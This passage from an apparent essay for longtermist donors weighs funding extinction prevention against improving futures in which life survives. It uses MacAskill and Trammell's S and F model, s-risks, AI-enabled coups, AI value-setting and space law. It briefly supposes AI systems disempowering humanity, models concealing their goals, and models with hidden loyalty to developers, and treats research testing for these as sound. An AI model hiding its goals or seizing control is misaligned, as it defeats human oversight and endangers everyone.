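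S can be higher than the chance that humans survive, because an AI civilisation of some worth also counts as survival in the model. Suppose a donor puts human extinction at 70%, entirely through AI takeover, and thinks that half of those takeovers would lead to such a civilisation. S is then 65%, which is the 30% chance that humans survive plus the 35% chance that such a civilisation replaces them. F has to change too, because it is now an average that includes futures AI systems control.

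MacAskill and Trammell regard values from S = 65% and F = 50% to S = 99% and F = 1% as reasonable. The ratio ranges from 1.9 to 9,801 across these values, and they settle on a figure on the order of 100. (The last row of their table for proportional changes gives the gains from solving each problem completely, though the columns are labelled as gains from a 1% reduction. The correct figures are 0.000001 and 0.009801, which give the same ratio.) Nobody who expects early extinction falls within this range, since S is never below 65%.

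The larger ratios can mislead a donor who is unsure of S and F. If the two ends of the range are equally likely, the average of the two ratios is about 4,900, but a donor should average the gains before comparing them. Solving the problem of survival gains 0.175 in one case and 0.0001 in the other, an average of about 0.088. Solving the problem of lost value gains 0.325 or 0.98, an average of about 0.65, which is only about 7.5 times as much. The ratio of 9,801 is so large because work on survival can achieve almost nothing in that case, though it can achieve much more in the other.

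It's also doubtful that equal fractions of the two problems are equally hard to remove. Removing a tenth of the shortfall in F would raise F from 10% to 19%, almost doubling the value of the future. A grant that did this is as hard to believe in as one that cut a 95% risk of extinction by a tenth. If a given effort instead raises the odds of S or F by the same small percentage, the ratio is (1 − F)/(1 − S), which is 4.5 in the example.

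The ratio also depends on the benchmark. If MacAskill and Trammell had chosen a best feasible future half as good, F would be 20% and the ratio would fall from 36 to 16, although nothing about the world or any grant would have changed. Comparing percentage changes avoids this problem. Whatever the benchmark, making surviving futures 1% better than expected is worth exactly as much as raising S by 1% of its level, from 80% to 80.8%. The low F matters because it leaves more room for improvement. F could rise tenfold, while S can rise by at most a quarter.

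The possibility of aliens lowers F further. MacAskill and Trammell think there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no life from Earth did. Some of what we achieve would then only replace what aliens would have achieved. Suppose aliens would use half the resources we would have used, use them as well as we would, and split them evenly with us if we met. Under MacAskill and Trammell's formula, an F of 10% then falls to about 7.7%, and the ratio rises from 36 to 48.

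These figures describe the size of a problem. MacAskill and Trammell are much less confident about how much spending can help.

### Flaws that people may not notice

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They measure a future's value by comparing it with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction, so a future as good as a 10% chance of the best one is worth 0.1. They admit that their conclusion isn't intuitive on this definition, and that few people would exchange a pleasant and certain future for a gamble that would probably kill everyone. A donor who would accept the gamble only with at least a 60% chance of success values the pleasant future at 0.6.

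Moorhouse and MacAskill start their argument from history. Since the beginning of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishment, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. They think the present is no exception. Farming causes intense suffering to tens of billions of animals a year, which may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare. Opponents of abortion see a catastrophe in the more than 70 million abortions a year, and many socialists see one in extreme inequality.

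They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace and freedom, on a restored Earth or beyond it, with very little animal suffering. Even this future could lose most of the possible value in ways its inhabitants might never notice:

- If more happy lives make the world better, a galaxy of them could be worth billions of times as much as a single solar system.
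- If society treats digital minds as property, vast numbers of them may live far worse lives than they could have. If it gives them full voting rights, they may soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster for anyone who thinks human values have special importance.
- If only pleasant experience matters, rich and varied human lives waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. If knowledge and friendship also matter, a future full of blissful but passive minds is nearly worthless.

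On many of these questions no choice is safe, because what one theory requires is a catastrophe on another.

The present looks bad according to many moral theories, but this doesn't show that the future will be bad according to the correct one. Some present wrongs may also end without moral progress. Factory farming, for example, could disappear because meat substitutes became cheaper. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the great wrongs of the past came from people's moral beliefs, not from scarcity, so wealth alone won't prevent new ones. This seems right for digital minds, since a rich society could exploit them as easily as a poor one could.

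### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a model to show how one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. In their model, the future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, although the average factor is 0.5. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48.

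If the best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile, as in the definition of F, its value in this model is about 0.64. F is then 0.031/0.64, or about 5%, which is close to MacAskill's own estimate. But the result depends heavily on the details:

| Assumption | F |
|---|---|
| Two independent factors | 25% |
| Five independent factors | 5% |
| Ten independent factors | 0.9% |
| Five factors that always take the same value | 17% |
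| Five independent factors, none below 0.5 | at least 24% |

A society that is good at correcting its mistakes would probably do well on several factors at once, so treating the factors as independent is a strong assumption. Such a society might also avoid very low scores. The number of factors depends partly on how finely one divides up value, and nobody has a principled way to count them. The model therefore illustrates well how F could be low, but it is poor evidence that F is low.

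The model also leaves out negative values, so a future with great freedom and diversity but widespread agony could never score below zero, even though it would be worse than nothing.

### Theories on which good futures are common

How rare good futures are depends largely on which theory of value is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory "fussy" if it implies that few likely futures are at least half as good as the best feasible one, and "easygoing" if it implies that many are. They apply this test to futures in which people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes, whatever those may be.

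Under total utilitarianism, only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, because value has no upper limit and twice the resources can produce twice the good. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. A society that used every galaxy could still fall far short if it used them badly, because the best experiences may be many times better than ordinary ones. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

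A donor might avoid this result by holding that value has an upper limit and that common-sense utopia comes close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this works for only one kind of limit and fails if the limit applies to the whole universe. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity's share is so small that the value it adds again grows almost in proportion to its resources.

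If the limit applies to humanity's own contribution, the result depends on how the theory combines good and bad. Suppose that *x* star systems' worth of good things has a value of *x*/(1 + *x*), so one star system is worth 0.5 and a million are worth almost 1. A civilisation then fills every reachable galaxy with good lives but also contains two star systems' worth of suffering. If the theory applies the formula to good and bad separately and then subtracts, the future is worth about 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, so a minute share of suffering removes about two-thirds of its value. If the theory subtracts the bad from the good before applying the formula, the same future is worth almost 1.

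Only this last method is easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to accept. Under it, a million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of equally great suffering cancel out, leaving a future no better than extinction. Adding one happy star system would raise that future's value to 0.5. But the unlimited theory has awkward implications too. As they point out, it ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A donor may reasonably find this harder to accept.

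Donors who are unsure which theory is right can average over them, but the method of averaging greatly affects the answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three equally likely theories, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8, for a simple average of about 0.53. If a donor were sure that survival would lead to common-sense utopia, F would be 53%, and with S at 80% the ratio would be 3.5 instead of 36.

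Moorhouse and MacAskill object that the simple average treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every theory. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under the simple average, this discovery would have cut the unlimited theory's weight in decisions about fixed-size outcomes to less than a billionth of what it had been. They find this absurd and tentatively favour methods that give the unlimited theory more influence. The choice of method can move a donor's F from near zero to more than half, so a donor shouldn't treat either figure as settled.

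### Whether people will aim at the best future

A narrow target can still be a likely outcome if people aim for it. Few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people might steer towards the best futures in the same way.

People with very different moralities agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, which gives some hope that most people will eventually agree on what is good and want to promote it. Forethought doubts that the current agreement will last, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to choose between ends that differ, such as the most pleasant life and the life that best satisfies a person's preferences. Past moral progress is also weak evidence for this hope. We judge earlier values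 by our own, so history would seem to have moved in the right direction whatever had happened. Some progress also came because mistreated groups protested, but chickens and minds designed never to complain cannot protest.

Forethought argues that moral convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them won't act on them. If there aren't, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have no reason to reach the same detailed view. Two people could both become utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best, and so about what to do with most of the universe.

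Another hope is that wealth will make people generous, since they run out of selfish uses for money before they run out of good causes. Billionaires' current giving only weakly supports this. They hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

Forethought puts more hope in trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants to maximise total welfare, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. For this to work, only some people with power need to have the right values. Trade works badly when both sides want as many resources as possible for different purposes, and it may not happen if a few people seize power or a majority bans what the minority values.

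In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put F below 1%. He raised his estimate to about 10% because of the arguments for trade and convergence, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. It could easily change again, since argument alone has changed it this much in a few years. With S at 80%, the ratio is 396 if F is 1%, 76 if F is 5%, and 36 if F is 10%.

In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session from April 2026, Moorhouse listed several ways someone could coherently expect a much higher F. They might trust future people to discover what is truly valuable, or to reflect much as they would. They might want only their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to contain nothing repugnant. Or their values might take so few resources to satisfy that others would readily agree to satisfy them. He thinks these positions are weaker than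 they look but not hopeless. The last two seem to describe many people's values fairly well. For a donor who holds them, the main dangers are extinction and a seizure of power, and the unused potential of distant galaxies hardly matters.

A participant in the same discussion objected to thinking of the best future as a destination. They suggested that if humanity will probably miss it, it might be wiser to improve institutions so that society reliably moves towards something better. This is a good objection to plans that help only if everything goes right. But it does not apply to the S and F model, because there raising F from 10% to 20% is worth as much as raising it from 80% to 90%.

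### When F is negative

If F is negative, S × F falls as S rises, so preventing extinction does harm. At F = −5%, each extra percentage point of survival lowers the value of the future by 0.0005. Forethought counts risks of astronomical suffering, known as s-risks, under F rather than S. Moorhouse said in the discussion that the series left out negative futures to keep its argument focused, not because he and MacAskill thought them very unlikely or not worth attention.

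Threats are one way a rich and advanced future could become terrible. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them to extort resources from someone who does care. Forethought warns that, on moral theories that give suffering extra weight, the future could lose most of its value if even a small share of resources goes into carrying out such threats.

Whether F is positive or negative can depend on how much extra weight suffering gets. Suppose the good in surviving futures is worth 10% of the best feasible future on average, and the bad amounts to 2% before any extra weight. F is then 2% (10% − 8%) if suffering counts four times as much as happiness, and −10% (10% − 20%) if it counts ten times as much. MacAskill estimates that bad things deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things, so his range includes both results. He still suspects that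 work to make good futures better should usually come before work on s-risks, partly because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of bad things.

The arguments for a low F also make a negative F more likely, so a donor who relies on them should consider both. If a good future requires many things to go right, a typical surviving future contains little value to offset any suffering. Suffering doesn't seem to require such a combination, since intense pain is bad whatever else is present. In the five-factor model, the average future achieves about 5% of the best feasible value, so average suffering equivalent to 6% of that value would make survival bad on balance.

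Preventing a catastrophe could do harm even if F is positive on average, because the worlds that need saving tend to be the worse ones. If F in the earlier example were 22% in well-run worlds and −2% in badly run ones, the average would still be 10%. But a world saved by a grant has a 95% chance of being badly run, so its expected F would be about −0.8%. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge this possibility in a footnote.

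### Whether preventing extinction is good in expectation

People with suffering-focused views think reducing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, and some think no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. They point out that simply adding up welfare has a disturbing implication. A world with any number of perfect lives could be worse than a world with an even greater number of people in constant agony, as long as the second world also had enough people whose lives were barely worth living. But the strictest suffering-focused views imply something many find just as hard to accept, which is that a vast and wonderful civilisation would be worse than an empty universe if a single person in it suffered terribly enough.

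Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, examine whether preventing extinction does more good than harm. They assume that people or their descendants will settle space if they survive, because such futures contain nearly all the beings who might ever live.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by extrapolating from the present. Human welfare is probably positive on average, the welfare of farm animals is probably negative, and that of wild animals is unclear but may be negative. Insects and spiders outnumber people by between 100 million and 10 billion to one, so the overall balance depends on how much they count. In the authors' model, a future in space is good if each being's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, but bad if it is weighted by the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human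 gets a ten-thousandth of a human's weight by the first method and a hundredth by the second. They conclude that extrapolation can't settle whether the future would be good.

Their main argument is that future people will probably care about some of the things we would value on reflection, or about things to which we are indifferent, and are very unlikely to want exactly what we think is bad. Since these people will have powerful tools, they should on average create more value than disvalue.

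The weakness in this argument is that people can cause great suffering without wanting to. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves observe that people developed factory farming to get meat, not to hurt animals. Future societies might similarly mistreat digital minds because it is slightly convenient, or spread wildlife to other planets because they find it beautiful. A one-in-a-million chance of filling a million planets with wildlife adds as much expected wild-animal suffering as one more Earth. Future people's intentions are therefore a poor guide to what happens to beings without power, even if they may be a good guide to what people do for one another.

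Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the case for ensuring that humanity survives gains little from the argument that wiser generations could then decide whether to settle space. In their view, most of the expected disvalue comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make that decision worse than we would.

If humans go extinct, another species, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might settle space instead, perhaps with worse results. If human settlement would do harm, and others would settle the same space after our extinction with probability *p*, then preventing extinction reduces expected harm only if their settlement would be more than 1/*p* times as bad as ours. If *p* is 50%, it must be more than twice as bad. It would have to be worse still if the others arrived much later, because they could reach fewer galaxies. Nobody has good evidence about how aliens would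 treat the weak, so this argument should change a donor's decisions only slightly. It also has little force when the cause of extinction is an AI that would itself settle space, because the comparison is then between human settlement and that AI's.

Finally, they argue that many efforts to prevent extinction also prevent smaller catastrophes that could leave civilisation crueller or less stable, and that these efforts often promote peace and international cooperation. These benefits seem real even to a donor who thinks F is negative, but that donor could fund cooperation directly, without also paying for work that only makes survival more likely.

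Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing extinction risk seems positive in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences, with results from neutral to extremely positive. In a later response, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues give reasons why it could be negative. They disagree largely about how much suffering counts and what happens to powerless beings, and neither side has evidence strong enough to persuade someone who starts from different values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion is the more plausible one for a donor who weighs happiness and suffering about equally, but it is close to a guess for a donor who gives suffering ten times the weight.

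A negative F would not justify trying to make extinction more likely. Such an attempt would threaten everyone now alive, betray people with other values and risk leaving a damaged and more brutal world. It would also rely entirely on a moral view that might be wrong. A donor who believes that F is negative can instead stop funding work whose only long-run effect is to raise S, and support work to prevent the worst futures.

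Doubt about whether F is positive lowers the value of raising S but not of raising F. Suppose a donor thinks F has a 70% chance of being 10% and a 30% chance of being −10%. The average is 4%, so raising S by one point is worth 0.0004 instead of 0.001. Raising F by one point is still worth 0.008, because improving a surviving future does equal good whether its value starts above or below zero. A point of F is therefore worth 20 times as much as a point of S, up from 8 times.

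If the two signs were equally likely, raising S would have no expected value for the long-run future under this model. The interests of people alive today would still be a reason to prevent extinction, and there may be others. Fanciullo reports in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several theorists think extinction is worth preventing partly because humanity itself is valuable, and not only for the welfare of future lives. A donor who agrees has a reason to value survival that F doesn't include, since F estimates only future welfare.

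## Whether money can improve the futures in which life survives

On MacAskill and Trammell's figures, raising F by one percentage point does eight times as much good as raising S by one point. This matters to a donor only if money can raise F, and many people who accept the figures doubt that it can.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists often estimate the good an extra dollar does by multiplying three factors. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases those resources, which is larger when others spend little.

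Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing existential catastrophe and $20 million on improving the futures in which life survives. An extra $1 million would raise spending on survival by 0.1% and spending on better futures by 5%, so work on better futures is 50 times as neglected. If that work is 50 times less tractable, the extra $1 million would solve the same fraction of either problem.

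In Forethought's supplement, MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on Surviving but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. They call the neglectedness figure a rough guess and are least certain about tractability.

They expect the difference in neglectedness to last. Most people don't want to die, so governments are likely to spend much more on preventing extinction as the danger becomes obvious. There is no similar demand for using distant galaxies well. Part of their evidence is the trillion-dollar sum that Americans would supposedly pay to avoid a small risk of catastrophe. Two commenters questioned this evidence in Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion. Christopher Clay observed that governments spend far more per life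 on air safety than on preventing disease, and Tremlett added that they would pay far more than the official value of a life to free hostages. The sum is therefore a poor forecast of spending, but fear of death is still likely to lead to more spending than concern for distant galaxies.

That fear also makes the chance of survival easier to improve, since telling people about the danger may be enough. Some work on better futures will meet opposition, for example from people who would lose money if AI systems had welfare rights. One foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research by itself, but governments have to agree on rules for AI rights or space.

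MacAskill and Trammell reply that tractability usually varies less than scale or neglectedness. If returns are logarithmic and doubling the resources for an ordinary problem solves 10% of it, doubling them for a problem ten times less tractable solves 1%. Solving 10% of the less tractable problem would take about 1,000 times the resources. If work on Flourishing is 100 times less tractable than an ordinary problem, a thousandfold increase in resources would solve only 1% of it. But when S is 80% and F is 10%, solving that 1% is worth as much as removing 36% of the risk of existential catastrophe.

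### From a hundredfold difference to "comparable"

MacAskill and Trammell estimate that the scale of Flourishing is about 100 times that of Survival. If neglectedness and tractability cancel, the next dollar should do about 100 times as much good if it goes to Flourishing. Even the least favourable combination of their guesses (10 times as neglected, 100 times less tractable) leaves Flourishing with a tenfold advantage. Yet they conclude only that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as Survival.

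The figure of 100 may be too high. Averaging the gains at the two ends of the range for S and F gives a ratio of about 7.5, in which case the advantage of Flourishing could be anywhere from 0.75 to 75.

Calling Surviving and Flourishing "comparable" is also more accurate for total spending than for the next dollar. Under logarithmic returns, the ideal split of total spending depends only on scale and tractability. If Flourishing has 100 times the scale and is 10 to 100 times less tractable, it should get between one and ten times as much money as Surviving. It now gets a tenth to a hundredth as much, so until the totals are much closer, a donor with $10 million should give all of it to Flourishing. In practice, there may be too little to fund. MacAskill and Trammell admit that it is often hard to contribute usefully, and think the most important work now is basic research and founding organisations.

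The best reason for caution is that a grant usually addresses only one of the obstacles to a good future. Mia and Will's estimates for 2035, described earlier, multiply the probabilities of four conditions. Removing one obstacle completely, with the other probabilities unchanged, would raise the value of the future by these percentages:

| Obstacle removed | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control nearly everything | 25% | 16% |
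| Another catastrophe ruins the future | 4% | 3% |
| Too few people with power have good enough values | 54% | 413% |
| People reflect badly or fail to bargain | 82% | 140% |

Eliminating a 20% risk of existential catastrophe would raise the value of the future by 25%. Seizures of power are therefore about as large a problem as survival, or a slightly smaller one. Work to prevent them can be a better use of money than work on survival only if it is more neglected or more tractable. On Will's figures, most of the shortfall comes from people's values and how well they reflect and bargain, which are much harder to change with grants.

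### Preventing AI-enabled seizures of power

Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. AI systems that could do their work would make it easier for a few people to take power and keep it. Forethought notes that many people work against autocracy but very few work to prevent AI-enabled military coups, and it considers this prevention work plausibly the most effective part of the field at present.

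A grant now would mostly pay for people's time. It could fund a lawyer to draft rules requiring military AI systems to refuse illegal orders, an engineer to test models for hidden loyalty to their developers, or an adviser to help companies write the whistleblower provisions that Hutchinson recommends.

Preventing a coup could have a lasting effect because a successful one might be permanent. MacAskill argued in Tremlett's symposium that advanced AI could enforce a regime's rules indefinitely and even keep its rulers alive. But another coup could be attempted later, so it matters how long a safeguard lasts. If the risk is 2% a year for ten years, a safeguard that halves the risk for one year raises the chance of avoiding a coup over the decade by 0.8 percentage points, while one that halves it for all ten years raises that chance by 8.7 points. Donors should therefore consider who could remove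 a safeguard. Company policies are easy to introduce, but the executives they are meant to restrain can cancel them. Laws are harder to pass and harder to repeal, though they don't prevent a coup in another country.

### Choosing the values that AI systems are given

AI companies already decide which values to train into their systems, so donors can fund work on a small version of the problem now. Forethought wants developers to choose values that would lead AI systems to create a good future even if they disempower humanity. If humans keep control, the same values should lead the systems to help society reach "viatopia", roughly a position from which it can go on to a very good future. The choice of values can improve a future in which AI disempowers humanity only if alignment partly succeeds, because the choice makes no difference to a system that absorbs none of them.

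A grant could pay researchers to compare sets of values and test how models trained on them behave. It could also pay for software, such as the "bargain solver" that a contributor to the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) proposed. This tool would let AI systems find the agreement that gives every group as much as possible of what it wants. The contributor offered to help anyone able to build it find funding.

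For example, suppose the majority cares nine times as much about issue A as about issue B, while the minority cares four times as much about B as about A. If they vote on each issue separately, the majority gets everything and the minority gets nothing. If the majority decides A and the minority decides B, the majority gets 90% of what it wants and the minority gets 80%. The tool would need honest information about how much each group cares, and groups would have a reason to exaggerate.

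Developers may copy an approach that works from one model to the next, and an advanced system might then keep its goals far longer than any human institution does. But a company can retrain its models at any time, and a competitor with different values may overtake it. Tremlett doubts that developers can control the values of superintelligent systems, because they understand present models poorly and a model's output may not reveal its goals. In his *Discussion Thread* (2025), he added that he knew of no uncontroversial value to instil beyond those that ordinary safety work already covers. Maxime Riché suggested giving AI systems the goal of working out which goals to pursue. This is less controversial than choosing a complete morality, but developers would still have to decide what counts as doing this well.

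### Rules for resources in space

Governments will soon have to decide who owns what companies mine from asteroids. Forethought hopes these decisions will set precedents for much larger ones, such as how to divide up the galaxies. A grant could pay space lawyers to draft rules and present them to officials. Sensible proposals may meet little resistance now, while so little is at stake.

Tyler John, a researcher and grantmaker, offered a similar reason in the symposium. In his deliberately cynical view, attempts to change the long-term future are power grabs by people with particular values. Many people compete for power today, but few compete for power in the distant future, so changes that shift power only later are more neglected.

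The effect could last if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever settled a system first could then keep it for billions of years, and the original division of space would be permanent.

But precedents are weak protection when the stakes rise so much. A country with superintelligent AI and a large lead could ignore an agreement about asteroids, and opposition to such agreements, absent now, would appear once the resources became valuable. Large-scale settlement would also come well after advanced AI, which could by then do most of the legal and diplomatic work itself. MacAskill and Trammell accept that this often greatly reduces the value of early work, but argue that it can be worth doing even after a 90% reduction. If work on space law starts out 7.5 times as valuable as work on survival, instead of 100 times, a 90% reduction makes it less valuable than work on survival.

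Rules can also just move resources from one group to another. A voter in *Discussion Thread* worried that if utilitarians captured 5% more of the universe, everyone else would have 5% less, and feared teaching other communities to think this way. Rules that help groups trade are less open to this objection than rules that favour one group's values.

### The Existential Choices debate

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the EA Forum held a debate in which voters marked how strongly they agreed or disagreed that, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of our extinction than to raise the value of futures in which we survive. In *Announcing*, Tremlett, the organiser, asked them to consider where the next uncommitted funder or talented person would do the most good, so they had to judge tractability as well as scale. He counted work as raising the value of futures only if it did so by means other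 than preventing extinction. Avoiding permanent dictatorship and other terrible forms of survival therefore counted as raising value.

The vote count is hard to interpret because voters understood the question differently. William Kiely voted fairly strongly for preventing extinction, but only after deciding to ignore the definition under which a surviving AI civilisation counts as our survival. Owen Cotton-Barratt treated nearly all AI risk as a threat to the value of the future and voted the other way. Both could still support the same alignment grant. jackva, another forum member, saw little use in the debate because few projects fall predictably on one side.

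Tractability was a common reason for voting to prevent extinction. A voter called Buck thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Derek Shiller disagreed, arguing that everyone has a reason to prevent extinction, while few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another participant objected that almost every political movement is trying to improve the future. Shiller answered that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years, and that few have plans for a time when advanced AI is common.

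David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, made the fullest case for doubt. He argued that the likely causes of extinction are fairly well known and people have some idea how to avoid them, but the possible futures after survival are far more numerous and poorly understood, and there is little evidence about how to guide a civilisation over centuries. He thought that most interventions would do good in some plausible futures and harm in others, and that nobody can say which are more likely.

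This last point could justify much of the caution in Forethought's conclusion. If a grant has a 55% chance of doing good and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. At 50.5% and 49.5%, it is a hundredth, which would cancel the hundredfold advantage. The objection is stronger against some proposals than others. A rule about asteroids could easily do harm in the long run, but preventing an AI-enabled coup would make things worse in few plausible futures.

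Nick Laing, who largely agreed with Manheim, listed deliberate efforts whose effects had lasted, including the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and the ban on poison gas. He pointed out that they succeeded by changing laws and norms at the time, and wanted to see a similar path for any new proposal. His list is a good answer to a voter in the discussion thread who thought such work would be almost worthless after 20 years. It is weaker evidence about the return on a grant because it leaves out the movements that failed.

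John replied to Manheim that advanced AI would make the future easier to steer. If people build powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals, and those agents face no serious competition, then choosing their goals largely determines what happens. Shiller argued more generally that institutions have drifted from their purposes because people vary and outside events intervene, but that technology may allow institutions that maintain themselves. Manheim answered that giving powerful agents well-understood goals is the aim of alignment research, which most people would count as preventing existential risk. He is right that John's argument depends on solving alignment, but solving it would leave open which goals to choose, so someone who wanted to raise F would still have work to do.

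The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised a related worry in the symposium. Extinction is permanent, but changes in values and institutions tend to fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that he thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, and that present changes need only last until lock-in happens. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he had not thought about it much. If he is right, the case for better futures is weaker but does not disappear, since lock-in could still be likely.

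Jim Buhler challenged both sides of the debate in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (2025). Deciding whether reducing existential risk is good in the long run requires weighing many uncertain considerations, such as what aliens would do with the space we leave empty. Two experts could know the same arguments and still disagree, because each must make judgement calls that no argument can settle. Buhler suggested that evolution may have favoured optimism about having descendants, whether or not it is correct. This would be a reason to trust such judgements less, though he stressed that it would not show that survival is bad.

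A commenter named Cody replied that anyone can invent an evolutionary story for almost any belief, including pessimism, and that Buhler needed evidence that natural selection had produced this one. Cody added that many people feel neutral about creating happy lives, which is surprising if evolution pushed people the other way. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that all reasoning starts from judgements that nobody can independently verify. If that made them untrustworthy, he argued, people would have to give up every belief, including the belief that everyone dying would be bad. Another participant thought this compared unlike things, since a judgement about total welfare across the cosmos needs much more support than ordinary beliefs.

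Chappell's reply works well against complete scepticism, but the last objection still has force. Most people are confident that billions of deaths would be terrible, but that gives them little basis for judging the welfare of digital minds in a million years. Buhler's argument also applies less to preventing a dictatorship than to making the future bigger, because someone trying to prevent a dictatorship has to judge that freedom is better than tyranny but need not know whether the future is better than nothing.

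### If advanced AI is close

MacAskill and Trammell concede that work on Flourishing may not produce results in time. The fields of AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop, and superintelligence might arrive before a new field could develop. They therefore think the most neglected kinds of work look more promising if advanced AI is at least three years away, which for a grant made now means late 2029 or later.

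A donor can roughly account for this by multiplying a project's value by the chance that it takes effect before advanced AI arrives. If a project needs three years to have any effect and there is a 30% chance that advanced AI arrives sooner, the project keeps about 70% of its value. If the chance is 90%, it keeps about 10%, which would eliminate a 7.5-fold advantage over another project but reduce a 100-fold advantage only to tenfold. Work on survival can also take years, so a fair comparison is between two particular projects, each adjusted for how soon it could have an effect.

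A short horizon also has an advantage, because a grant's effects have less time to fade before lock-in. Suppose a project takes three years to work and then loses 5% of its remaining effect each year until lock-in. If lock-in comes after two years, the project achieves nothing. If it comes after five years, 90% of the effect remains, compared with 70% after ten years and 25% after thirty. Fading is therefore a reason to doubt Forethought's tentative advice to plan such work for 2045, unless early grants build a field that grows faster than their direct effects fade.

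One voter in the discussion thread argued for putting survival first because some dangerous technologies will arrive soon and are most likely to cause extinction in their early years, which leaves time to improve the future afterwards. The voter acknowledged that this argument is weaker for superintelligence, the main such technology, because people may fix the values that rule the future while they are creating it.

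Of the three proposals, work to prevent seizures of power best suits a short horizon. The danger could come with the first very capable AI systems, and a few companies and government departments could adopt safeguards within months. Research on the values of AI systems can also have quick effects if a leading developer wants to use it. New international rules for space would probably take more than three years, and the largest decisions they cover would come even later.

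Forethought advises many people interested in this work to build skills or savings until there are better opportunities, partly because Coefficient Giving would not want to fund many of these areas. A donor who expects advanced AI within three years has little reason to follow that advice and would do better to pay experienced people to work on coups and AI values now, even if that means spending less than the scale of the problem seems to justify.

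## Which research on values and strategy to do first when time is short

Someone paid to work on AI values still has to know which values to aim for. Research can help, but only if it is finished before the decisions it is meant to guide. A donor who expects advanced AI or extinction soon therefore has to choose carefully which questions to fund.

### Values, strategy and tactics

Rozendal and colleagues distinguish five kinds of research. Values research sets the goal, strategy research plans how to reach it, and tactics research works out how to carry out one part of the plan, such as building trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI development. The other two kinds support these three. Informing research gathers facts about the world, including how large each risk is. Improvement research makes the other kinds better, for instance by examining how much moral philosophers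 should rely on intuition.

Rozendal and colleagues warn that people who skip strategy research act on unexamined assumptions, such as the idea that if something is important, they should persuade influential people of it. But approaching the wrong policymakers, or approaching policymakers badly, could make governments take a danger less seriously.

On one view, the total value of research at each level, from values to strategy to tactics, follows an S-curve. Progress is slow at first because the questions are hard to separate and nobody can plan well for a goal that is still unclear. It speeds up as each good result raises several new questions worth answering, then slows again when researchers have either answered the big questions or found them intractable. By then the level below has usually got through its slow start, so the next unit of work does more good there. As a field matures,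 the best use of an extra researcher therefore moves from values to strategy and then to tactics.

If the curves have the standard logistic shape, the value of a little more work is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the share of the achievable results that researchers already have. Suppose they have 90% of the achievable results on values, 50% on strategy and 10% on tactics. Then *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 for values, 0.25 for strategy and 0.09 for tactics, so an extra researcher should work on strategy. Once strategy reaches 90% and tactics 50%, the next researcher should work on tactics.

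The rule applies only to extra resources. Rozendal and colleagues would keep some moral philosophers working on ethics, because they are trained for it, and would start some tactics research early.

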